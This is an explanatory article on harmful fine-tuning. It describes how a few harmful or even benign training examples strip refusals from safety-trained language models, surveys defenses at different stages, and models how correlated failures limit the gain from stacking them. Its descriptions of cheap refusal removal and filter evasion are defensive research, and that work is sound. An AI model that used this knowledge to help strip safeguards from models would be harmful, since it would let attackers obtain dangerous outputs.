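# When combining defenses against harmful fine-tuning adds protection

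## How harmful fine-tuning works and where defenses can act

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests, whether or not the person training it intends this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Companies routinely use it to get, for instance, a chatbot that answers in their own format or a classifier for their own documents. In 2023, several research groups showed that the same procedure can remove a model's refusals. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses that act before, during or after fine-tuning. The common advice to developers is to use several together, but it is much less clear how much protection the second or third defense adds.

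### What safety training installs

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Some of that text is harmful, and a model fresh from pre-training may well respond to a request for dangerous instructions by providing them. Developers therefore add safety training, also called alignment. One common form is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on harmful questions paired with safe answers, mostly refusals. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model with a reward signal based on people's judgments of its answers. Both methods change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but neither reliably deletes what the model learned in pre-training.

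A customer's fine-tuning changes the same weights by the same means. Each training example consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. Training starts from the safety-trained weights θ and looks for the change Δθ that minimizes

−Σ log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

where the sum runs over all the examples and p is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. In words, training makes the target answers as probable as it can. The formula has no term for keeping refusals intact. If the targets are harmful answers, lowering the sum means unlearning refusals, at least on those examples.

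### Why so little data is enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on three kinds of data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer nearly any harmful instruction, including instructions it had not trained on. Developers use thousands or millions of data points to train in the refusals that those ten examples removed. Ten examples with no openly toxic content had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which were not designed as attacks, also weakened refusals, though less. These models are old now, but *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that take sound as input.

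The evidence on harmless data is less consistent than the evidence on harmful data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on math problems, movie-review sentiment or code, and with even more when the data also contained harmful examples. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that sentiment data alone barely changed how harmful Llama2-7B was. But they had chosen a small learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) partly because it kept harm from rising. The damage from harmless data therefore seems to depend a good deal on the training settings, and a provider that controls those settings already has some protection.

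Huang and colleagues also looked for the cause by tracking loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given set of answers. The more harmful data they mixed in, the higher the loss on the original safety examples, which means the model was losing the refusals it had learned. Loss on harmful answers fell as training on harmful data went on, even for answers outside the training set. The model's embeddings, its internal numerical representations of text, also drifted away from where safety training had left them. This drift grew with the harmful share of the data, as did harm itself. The drift is therefore a plausible cause of the harm, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

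Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose a narrower explanation. They argue that a model trained on 100 harmless examples still represents safety-relevant features internally, but that the training has disrupted a pathway near the output that turns those features into a refusal. This would explain why refusals can collapse while general ability drops only mildly, and why a few safety examples restore them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects further explanations from the literature: safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, occupy a sparse set of weights, or leave the model prone to return toward its pre-training behavior. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Which ones are true matters for combining defenses, because the same update may well defeat two defenses that protect the same pathway.

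### How researchers measure the damage

Three quantities recur in the experiments. The first is the poison ratio, usually written *p*, which is the fraction of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. A file of 1,000 examples with *p* = 0.1 contains 100 harmful ones, and *p* = 0 means none of the examples are harmful.

The harmful score is the percentage of test prompts for which a classifier judges the fine-tuned model's answer harmful, so a lower score is safer. Huang and colleagues use a moderation model as the classifier. Other groups ask GPT-4 to grade each answer from 1 to 5, or search the text for stock refusal phrases, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

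Fine-tuning accuracy measures how well the model does the user's task, such as the share of math problems with a correct final answer. It has to be reported with the harmful score, because a defense could keep the harmful score at zero by preventing the model from learning anything. A model can also become harmful without losing much accuracy. In the Llama2-7B experiments, accuracy hardly changed as the poison ratio rose, so a customer who checked only the task would have noticed nothing wrong.

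Small differences in any of these numbers deserve some suspicion. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether safety scores are repeatable, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to compare results across random seeds and lengths of training. A difference between one defense and two is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation across such runs.

### Who runs the training

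In a hosted service, the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model on its own machines. The customer can query the model but never holds the weights. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer controls only the data, while the provider controls the algorithm, its settings and the deployment. The customer may be an attacker, or may not have noticed harmful material in the data.

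Providers already use this control. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o-generation models, describes two checks on Azure. The first screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The second tests the finished model in a simulated conversation before deployment. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

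OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, the best known of these. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job on May 7, 2026, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models stay in service until OpenAI retires their base models. Hosted fine-tuning continues elsewhere, for example on Microsoft Foundry, which offers both OpenAI and open models.

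In the other setting, open weights, the developer publishes the weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them with any data and settings, as many times as they like. The developer cannot take the weights back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews attacks in both settings and concludes that safety removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once weights are public. In one of its examples, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing.

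They did it with low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a method used in both settings and in many of the defense experiments. LoRA freezes each of the model's original weight matrices *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Legitimate services also use LoRA for this saving. Thinking Machines, an AI company that rents out training, uses it so that many customers' runs can share the same hardware. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA also reduces the early loss of refusals when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data, but the effect weakens as the amount of fine-tuning grows.

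Some services fall between the two settings. With *Tinker*, Thinking Machines runs the computation on its machines, but the customer writes the training loop, picks the loss function and can download the resulting weights. Customers can also fine-tune the company's own model, Inkling, on Tinker, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling can be downloaded separately. A provider in this position could still screen the data that passes through its machines, but it cannot control what happens after the weights are downloaded.

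### The stages of defense

Huang and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training itself, before anyone else fine-tunes the model. Vaccine, an early example, perturbs the model's embeddings in the most damaging direction during this training and teaches the model to keep giving safe answers anyway. This is meant to help the model withstand the embedding drift that later fine-tuning causes.

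A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the data or the training procedure while the user's job runs. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the user's data so that the model rehearses its refusals while it learns the new task. Filtering the uploaded data is another defense at this stage. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones. Applied to 1,000 examples with a poison ratio of 0.1, such a filter would let through about 8 of the 100 harmful examples and discard about 33 of the 900 harmless ones. Eight harmful examples among about 870 harmless ones should do less damage than ten harmful examples on their own. However, the filter's error rates are a poor guide to how it would perform against an attacker who writes examples to get past it.

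A post-hoc defense is a repair, check or filter applied after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA is a repair that projects the fine-tuning update onto directions in which the safety-trained model differs from its untrained counterpart. The deployment tests at OpenAI and Microsoft are checks, as is the auditing agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), an AI system that inspects fine-tuning jobs for signs of an attack. In its best result, the agent caught 56.2% of the adversarial jobs and falsely flagged 1% of the benign ones. It caught some cipher attacks that dataset moderation had missed.

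Developers can intervene even earlier by filtering harmful documents out of the pretraining data, which leaves less harmful knowledge for later fine-tuning to bring back.

Whether a developer can insist on a given defense depends on the setting.

| Where the defense acts | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Developer, before launch | Developer, before release |
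| Alignment stage | Developer, before launch | Developer, before release |
| Fine-tuning stage | Provider, on every job | Nobody; the person fine-tuning may choose to use it |
| Post-hoc | Provider, before and during deployment | Nobody; the person fine-tuning may choose to use it |

The lower half of the right-hand column is the important part. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning-stage and post-hoc defenses require central control over training, which the publisher of open weights doesn't have. A company that wants a safe product may follow the publisher's advice and mix in safety examples, which helps against accidents. Someone who wants to remove the refusals will skip that step. Against such a person, the stack (the set of defenses that apply to the same model) includes only what the developer built in before release.

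With open weights, that shorter stack of defenses also faces a stronger attack, because the attacker sets the learning rate and the number of steps and can keep trying until something works. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore requires that any safeguard in the trained model survive adversarial fine-tuning if it is to hold once the weights are public. Few developers publish evidence on whether their safeguards do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have been released with a report of fine-tuning attacks run beforehand.

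### Do the reductions multiply?

Using several safeguards at once is usually called defense in depth. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that AI developers are adopting this strategy and that combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring strengthens overall protection. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the strategy as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", so that if one fails, others remain in place.

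That definition requires the defenses to be independent, an assumption that needs testing for harmful fine-tuning. Defenses at different stages act at different times and often use different methods, so there is reason to expect some independence. But they all protect the same weights against the same data file. Most of the literature cannot show whether they are independent because, as Huang and colleagues note, existing defenses typically address a single stage. In the experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that defenses from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and they list combining defenses across stages as an open problem.

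Suppose two defenses each halve the harmful score when used alone. If their reductions multiply, using both leaves a quarter of the original score. If both stop the same harmful answers and miss the same ones, using both leaves half, so the second defense adds overhead but no protection. If one defense interferes with the other, the pair can do worse than either alone.

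## How to calculate what a second defense adds

How much protection a second defense adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. This overlap is easiest to calculate for two detectors that inspect the same input, such as two moderation models that each read every example in an uploaded file. A harmful example gets through only if both miss it. Most fine-tuning defenses work differently and need a different formula, but the detector case shows most clearly what independence means and how much the result depends on it.

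### Two detectors and one input

Let *b*₁ be 1 when detector 1 misses an input and 0 when it catches it, and define *b*₂ in the same way for detector 2. The average of *b*₁ over all inputs is the miss rate *p*₁ (a miss rate here, not a poison ratio). The product *b*₁*b*₂ is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. For any two variables, the average of the product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(*p*(1−*p*)). Putting these together gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to chatbot safeguards:

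joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

If ρ is 0, the two detectors miss inputs independently, so their miss rates multiply. If ρ is 1, they miss the same inputs. When both detectors have a miss rate of 0.2, the square root is 0.16, so the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table also includes a much stronger pair of detectors and a much weaker one.

| Miss rate of each detector | Joint rate, ρ = 0 | Joint rate, ρ = 0.5 | Joint rate, ρ = 1 |
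|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00505 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, a second detector catches 80% of what the first one misses if the two are independent, but only 40% if ρ = 0.5. That is still worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a positive correlation reduces the gain from a second safeguard but doesn't necessarily remove it.

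Correlation raises the joint miss rate by the largest factor when both defenses are strong. For the pair that misses 1% each, a correlation of 0.5 makes the joint miss rate about 50 times as high as independence predicts. For the pair that misses 90% each, the same correlation hardly matters, because a second weak detector adds little even without it. If the two weak detectors never caught the same input, each would catch 10% and the pair would still miss 80%.

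*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual case for layering by multiplying the defenses' miss rates, but the result needs correcting if the defenses don't fail independently. The more defenses there are, the larger this correction can be. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

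### Why the correlation has a ceiling

Two detectors with different miss rates cannot have a correlation of 1. Suppose detector 1 misses 10% of inputs and detector 2 misses 50%. Even if detector 2 misses everything that detector 1 misses, it also misses another 40% of inputs that detector 1 catches, so the two records cannot match. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of the checks that AI agents' actions pass through, gives the highest possible value for *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂:

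ρ_max = √(*p*₁(1−*p*₂) / (*p*₂(1−*p*₁)))

For miss rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the highest possible correlation is one third. A correlation of 0.33 therefore means complete overlap for this pair, although it might look moderate. The joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.10, the same as for detector 1 alone. For this reason, Yang reports the correlation both in raw form and as a share of its maximum.

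Yang also converts joint miss rates into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent defenses that would produce the observed joint rate if each missed at the geometric mean of the stack's individual miss rates. For two defenses, it equals ln(joint rate) / ln√(*p*₁*p*₂). The pair with individual miss rates of 0.2 and a joint rate of 0.12 is worth 1.3 layers instead of 2. Complete overlap gives 1 only when the miss rates are equal. For the 0.1 and 0.5 pair it gives 1.54, so a reader who didn't know this minimum would think the weaker detector adds half a layer of protection when it adds none.

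For harmless inputs, by contrast, it is better if the detectors' errors overlap, because either detector can reject an input. If each wrongly rejects 5% of harmless examples, the pair rejects 9.75% when the errors are independent and only 5% when they coincide. Defenses that miss different harmful inputs may also wrongly reject different harmless ones, in which case the extra safety means losing more legitimate data.

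### A common cause sets a floor

Engineers who build backup systems for nuclear plants and railways usually model shared failures with a single number, the beta factor. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, traces it to the nuclear industry in 1974 and describes it as still the most widely adopted model of its kind. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several components fail at once. The remaining failures are independent. For *n* defenses that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

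β*p* + ((1−β)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the probability that two defenses both fail is 0.020 + 0.032, or about 0.05. A third defense lowers the total to 0.026. With ten, it is 0.020, and adding more cannot lower it further because β*p* does not depend on *n*. If a tenth of the failures in Dung and Mai's example had a common cause, all ten techniques would fail with probability 0.01, a hundred million times the probability if failures were independent. After the first few defenses, finding and removing the common cause helps more than adding another defense with the same weakness. Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about research priorities, arguing that a technique that fails under different conditions from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

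β is harder to determine. Where failure data are missing, the international safety standard IEC 61508 provides 37 checklist questions for estimating it, covering eight kinds of protective measure. According to Govardhan Rao, the resulting estimates are often conservative. In railway safety records, common-cause failures came mainly from how people operated the systems, while the standard's measures concentrate on design.

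Two defenses against harmful fine-tuning may both depend on the weight updates being small, even if their designs are quite different. An attacker who raises the learning rate would then defeat both, and comparing the two algorithms might not reveal this shared weakness.

Failures can be correlated even when the defenses share no mechanism, because some requests are harder to get answered than others. Suppose no attack succeeds on half of the harmful requests, and each defense fails independently on 40% of the other half. Each defense then has an overall failure rate of 0.2, but the joint rate is half of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08, twice the 0.04 that multiplication predicts. The correlation is 0.25, and it comes entirely from the mix of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed control for this by running the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards and measuring how well the two runs agree. Only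 agreement above that baseline can be attributed to the pairing of safeguards. The source of the correlation doesn't affect the predicted risk of a stack, but it matters when choosing a better second defense, since replacing one mechanism with another will not help much if the overlap comes from the requests.

### Successive changes to one set of weights

Most fine-tuning defenses change the model's weights rather than make separate decisions about an input. Depending on their stage, they change the starting weights θ, the update Δθ or the sum of the two. A model trained with two such defenses gives only one answer to each prompt, so if the answer is harmful, nobody can check which defense failed. The separate failure rates come from two other models, each trained with only one of the defenses.

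A moderation model misses the same examples whether or not another moderation model runs beside it, so its miss rate stays the same in the stack. The formula breaks down for weight repairs because their effect depends on the weights they receive. Safe LoRA's projection, for example, depends on the safety-trained weights, so an alignment-stage defense that changes those weights also changes the projection, which may improve or worsen it.

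If either detector can block an input, the formula also guarantees that the joint miss rate is no higher than the smaller of the two separate rates. Defenses that change the model's weights have no such guarantee. A repair could undo part of what an earlier defense installed, and the model could end up more harmful than it would be with the better defense alone.

Even for chatbot safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed limit the formula to safeguards that judge the same input in parallel, because a safeguard that rewrites the prompt changes the input to the next one. In their experiments, predictions based on measuring each safeguard separately underestimated the breach rate of the combined safeguards wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell the two apart.

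Some defenses against harmful fine-tuning fit the detector formula reasonably well. On Azure, Microsoft checks the data and the finished model separately, and a harmful job reaches deployment only if both checks miss it. The rates in the formula are then shares of jobs, not of prompts. But the second check can only stop harmful jobs that the first one missed, so its miss rate on all harmful jobs could misrepresent how much protection it adds.

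### The multiplicative baseline

For defenses that change weights, a better starting point is the harmful score itself. Let H₀ be the harmful score after fine-tuning without any defense, H₁ the score with defense 1 only and H₂ the score with defense 2 only. Defense 1 leaves a fraction H₁/H₀ of the original harm, and defense 2 leaves H₂/H₀. If each removes the same proportion in combination as it does alone, the stack's harmful score is H₀ multiplied by both fractions:

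multiplicative baseline = H₁·H₂ / H₀

The idea comes from the study of drug combinations, where it is called Bliss independence. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* (Demidenko and Miller, 2019) explains it with cells in a dish. If drug A leaves a fraction S_A of the cells alive and drug B leaves S_B, B can only act on the cells that survived A, so independent drugs together leave S_A × S_B. Some cells also die or multiply without treatment. Dividing each surviving fraction by S_C, the surviving fraction in an untreated control group, corrects for this, and the predicted surviving fraction for the combination becomes S_A × S_B / S_C. For defenses, harmful answers take the place of surviving cells, and the undefended model is the control group.

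Suppose the undefended model scores 80%, defense 1 alone lowers this to 40%, and defense 2 alone lowers it to 20%. If the reductions multiply, the combination scores 40 × 20 / 80 = 10%, which is the baseline. A score of 6% is better than the baseline, which pharmacologists call synergy. A score of 15% is worse than the baseline but still better than defense 2 alone. At 20%, defense 1 adds nothing to defense 2, and at 30% it makes the result worse.

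Pharmacologists would call every result above 10% antagonism, but a developer should care more about whether the stack beats its best single defense. If it doesn't, that is a reason to leave the other defense out, whereas missing the baseline is only a reason to expect less from the stack.

Bliss's original formula allowed for results in between. Vakil and Trappe (2019) present it in *Drug Combinations* with a correlation *r* between susceptibility to one drug and susceptibility to the other. The effects multiply when *r* = 0, and the combination has only the effect of the stronger drug when *r* = 1. It follows that for two detectors, *r* is ρ divided by its ceiling. For harmful scores, *r* is the distance from the baseline to the observed score, divided by the distance from the baseline to the better single defense's score. In the example, a stack that scores 15% has *r* = (15 − 10) / (20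 − 10) = 0.5. Values above 1 indicate interference.

An experiment that leaves out the undefended model can show whether the stack beats each defense alone, but not whether it beats the baseline. Suppose a paper reports 40% and 20% for the single defenses and 12% for the stack. If the undefended model scored 100%, the baseline is 8% and the stack does worse than multiplication predicts. If it scored 50%, the baseline is 16% and the stack does better. Multiplying 40% by 20% gives the correct baseline only if the undefended model answers every harmful request.

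All four numbers also need repeated runs. Demidenko and Miller test independence on a logarithmic scale, where the product becomes a sum and the hypothesis is

ln H₁ + ln H₂ − ln H₀ − ln H₁₂ = 0

with H₁₂ the score of the combination. They compare the average of this expression with the variation between runs in all four groups. In a simpler example without a control group, they looked at water fleas exposed to nickel and copper compounds. If the two compounds had acted independently, 17% more animals would have survived than actually did. With only three or four repeats per group, a gap of that size could plausibly have arisen by chance. Fine-tuning experiments that use one or two random seeds face the same problem. The logarithm also fails when a harmful score is zero, and when scores are close to zero, a handful of misjudged answers can turn apparent synergy into apparent interference.

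The baseline applies only to the conditions of the experiment. Demidenko and Miller note that two drugs may be synergistic at one pair of doses and not at others. Here, the dose could correspond to the poison ratio, the number of training steps or the strength of either defense, so one good result at a poison ratio of 0.1 is weak evidence that the combination will work well at 0.5.

Multiplying effects is also the wrong standard when two defenses work the same way. For drugs that can replace each other, pharmacologists use Loewe additivity, which adds doses instead of multiplying effects. If two fine-tuning defenses both mix safety examples into the user's data, adding the second mostly increases the dose of the first. The useful comparison is then with a single defense that uses the same total number of safety examples. The pair could match its multiplicative baseline and still do no better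 than that single defense.

### Protection as attack cost

A harmful score measures the result of one attack. If the attacker can continue training, the more relevant measure may be the work needed to restore harmful answers, counted in training steps, computing time, harmful examples or failed attempts. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes two strategies in computer security. In a blockade, the goal is for at least one defense to stop each attacker, and if the defenses are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their failure probabilities. In a delay strategy, each defense is expected to fail eventually, and the total delay is the sum of the times the attacker spends on each one.

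A second defense adds much less protection if an attacker who has learned to beat a defense can keep beating it than if they must beat both defenses afresh in every attempt. Suppose an attempt beats any given defense with probability 0.2. If the defenses are independent and the attacker learns nothing between attempts, each attempt beats both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 25, so the attacker fails 24 times on average before succeeding. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) considers an attacker who learns how to beat a defense and can then beat it every time. With *n* defenses, each beaten with probability *p* before the attacker learns how, the expected number of failures is *n*(1−*p*)/*p*, which is only 8 for two defenses. A third defense raises the expected number of failures from 24 to 124 for the attacker who learns nothing, but only from 8 to 12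 for the one who learns.

A fine-tuning attack may need fewer training steps to undo two defenses together than the sum of the steps needed to undo each alone. Suppose defense 1 takes 100 steps to undo and defense 2 takes 300. An attacker who has to undo them one after the other needs 400. But training on harmful answers updates all the trainable weights at once, in whatever direction makes those answers more likely, so the same steps may weaken both defenses. The total then approaches 300, and defense 1 adds almost nothing. This seems most likely when both defenses protect the same pathway from harmful request to refusal. If beating them takes different settings, such as a high learning rate for one and a low rate with long training for the other, a single run may not undo both in so few steps, and the total could even exceed the sum.

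In Lohn's 2025 model, delaying an attacker helps only if the defender has some chance of detecting the attacker during the attempts. If a hosted provider notices each failed attempt with probability 0.05, an attacker who fails 8 times stays undetected with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. With four defenses and 16 failed attempts, this probability falls to 0.44. Nobody monitors someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights at home, so extra cost protects only if it raises the total above what the attacker can afford or is willing to spend. Doubling the small cost of undoing Llama 2-Chat's safety training would stop few people.

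### The effect of repeated tries

A small chance of success per attack can become a large one over many attacks. If each of *N* independent attempts gets past the whole stack with probability *q*, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

Two independent defenses that each fail with probability 0.2 give *q* = 0.04. Over 40 attempts, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.96⁴⁰, or about 0.80. If the defenses have a correlation of 0.5, *q* is 0.12 and the figure rises to 0.99. (The 0.04 is a probability per attack. It is different from a harmful score of 4%, which is a share of test prompts after one attack.)

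Forty attempts is a realistic number, since TAMPERBENCH uses 40 trials to search for effective attacks, but the attempts are unlikely to be independent. When attempts resemble each other, the formula overestimates the chance of success. Lohn (2025) observes that copies of the same computer worm typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. Similarly, repeating a fine-tuning run with the same data and a new random seed will often give nearly the same result. If all 40 runs were exact copies, the chance of success would stay at 0.04.

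An attacker who searches over learning rates and training lengths can do better than the formula predicts. They use the results so far to choose the next settings, so later runs are more likely to succeed than the first. The 0.80 therefore illustrates how quickly risk can grow. The true figure for a particular stack could be higher or lower, and finding it requires running the search.

### Three different questions

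Researchers often describe defenses as failing together without stating what they held constant. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The right-hand column of the table adapts each question to fine-tuning.

| Question | What stays fixed | How to test it for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same harmful behaviors get past each defense? | The behavior; the attacker adapts to each defense separately | Find the best attack on each defense, then compare which harmful requests the two resulting models answer |
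| Do both defenses fail on one input? | The attack and the request | Fine-tune two models, each with one defense, on the same data with the same settings, then compare them request by request |
| What does an attacker achieve against the assembled stack? | Nothing; the attacker adapts to the whole stack | Apply both defenses to one model and search for the best attack on it |

A harmful behavior can get past each of two defenses separately even when no single prompt gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text and a classifier that judges meaning. An attacker may be able to get a request for bomb-making instructions past either one with a prompt written for that defense, but the fluent prompt that gets past the filter may not get past the classifier. The fine-tuning equivalent would be one data file that defeats an alignment-stage defense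 and a different file that defeats a data filter. Only an attack on the combined defenses can show whether a third file defeats both at once.

The joint-failure formula applies to questions about a single input, and attack cost applies to questions about the assembled stack. Experiments that compare a stack with the multiplicative baseline usually fall between the two, because they test the real combination but train every model on the same fixed data. An attacker who adapts to the stack can still use that fixed attack, so the harmful score from such an experiment is a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve.

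## Correlated failure in software, image classifiers and chatbot safeguards

The joint-failure formula needs a correlation that only an experiment can measure. Software engineers ran the best-known experiment of this kind in the 1980s, on separately written programs. Security researchers have since studied combined defenses for image classifiers and chatbots. None of these studies involved fine-tuning, but they show how often differently designed components fail together and how easily the evidence is misread.

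### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input and uses the majority answer. If the versions rarely fail, and fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong. Engineers were relying on this idea by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, for example, ran two programs side by side and disconnected if the outputs differed too much.

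Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same one million random inputs and compared every output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

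The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. Shared teaching doesn't explain the common faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

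Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. Two other programs both overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This made one fail on 231 inputs and the other on 37 of those 231. The correlation between their failures is still only about 0.4, the highest possible for two such different failure rates.

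Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may give less reliability than expected if versions failed independently, and that a system might need more versions to reach its target. They did not conclude that redundancy is useless.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who work independently could still produce programs that fail together. Let *d*(*x*) be the difficulty of input *x*, meaning the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work independently, the probability that both their programs fail on *x* is *d*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

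joint failure rate = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, so the programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even though their programmers never influenced each other.

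Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programmers get each hard input wrong, and nobody gets any other input wrong. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. But two typical programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, a hundred times as many.

In the same model, majority voting can make errors more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a vote among three is wrong 64.8% of the time. A stack in which any one safeguard can block a request doesn't have this problem.

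Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the result for one AI system that produces code and another that checks it:

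joint failure rate = (average of *d*₁) × (average of *d*₂) + covariance of *d*₁ and *d*₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method's programs fail on half of one hard 1% of inputs, and the other method's programs fail on half of a different 1%, no input makes both fail, so the pair does better than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory and that different decisions during development make different behavior likely. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much more.

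Ghanem expects the covariance to be higher when two AI systems share training data or a model family, because the same cases are then likely to be difficult for both. This is still a hypothesis for Ghanem's full cycle of building, defending and attacking software. The worry is also reasonable for fine-tuning defenses, since two defenses trained on the same harmful examples may both be weak against harm that those examples leave out.

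### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used the original specification and generated 69 programs from combinations of five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those on a million random inputs.

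| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs where two or more should fail if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Inputs where two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Ratio | 10 | 3.7 |

The smaller ratio doesn't really show that the AI programs were more diverse. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the coding agent did not remove the overlap either. Most of the shared failures came from two closely related conditions in the specification, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

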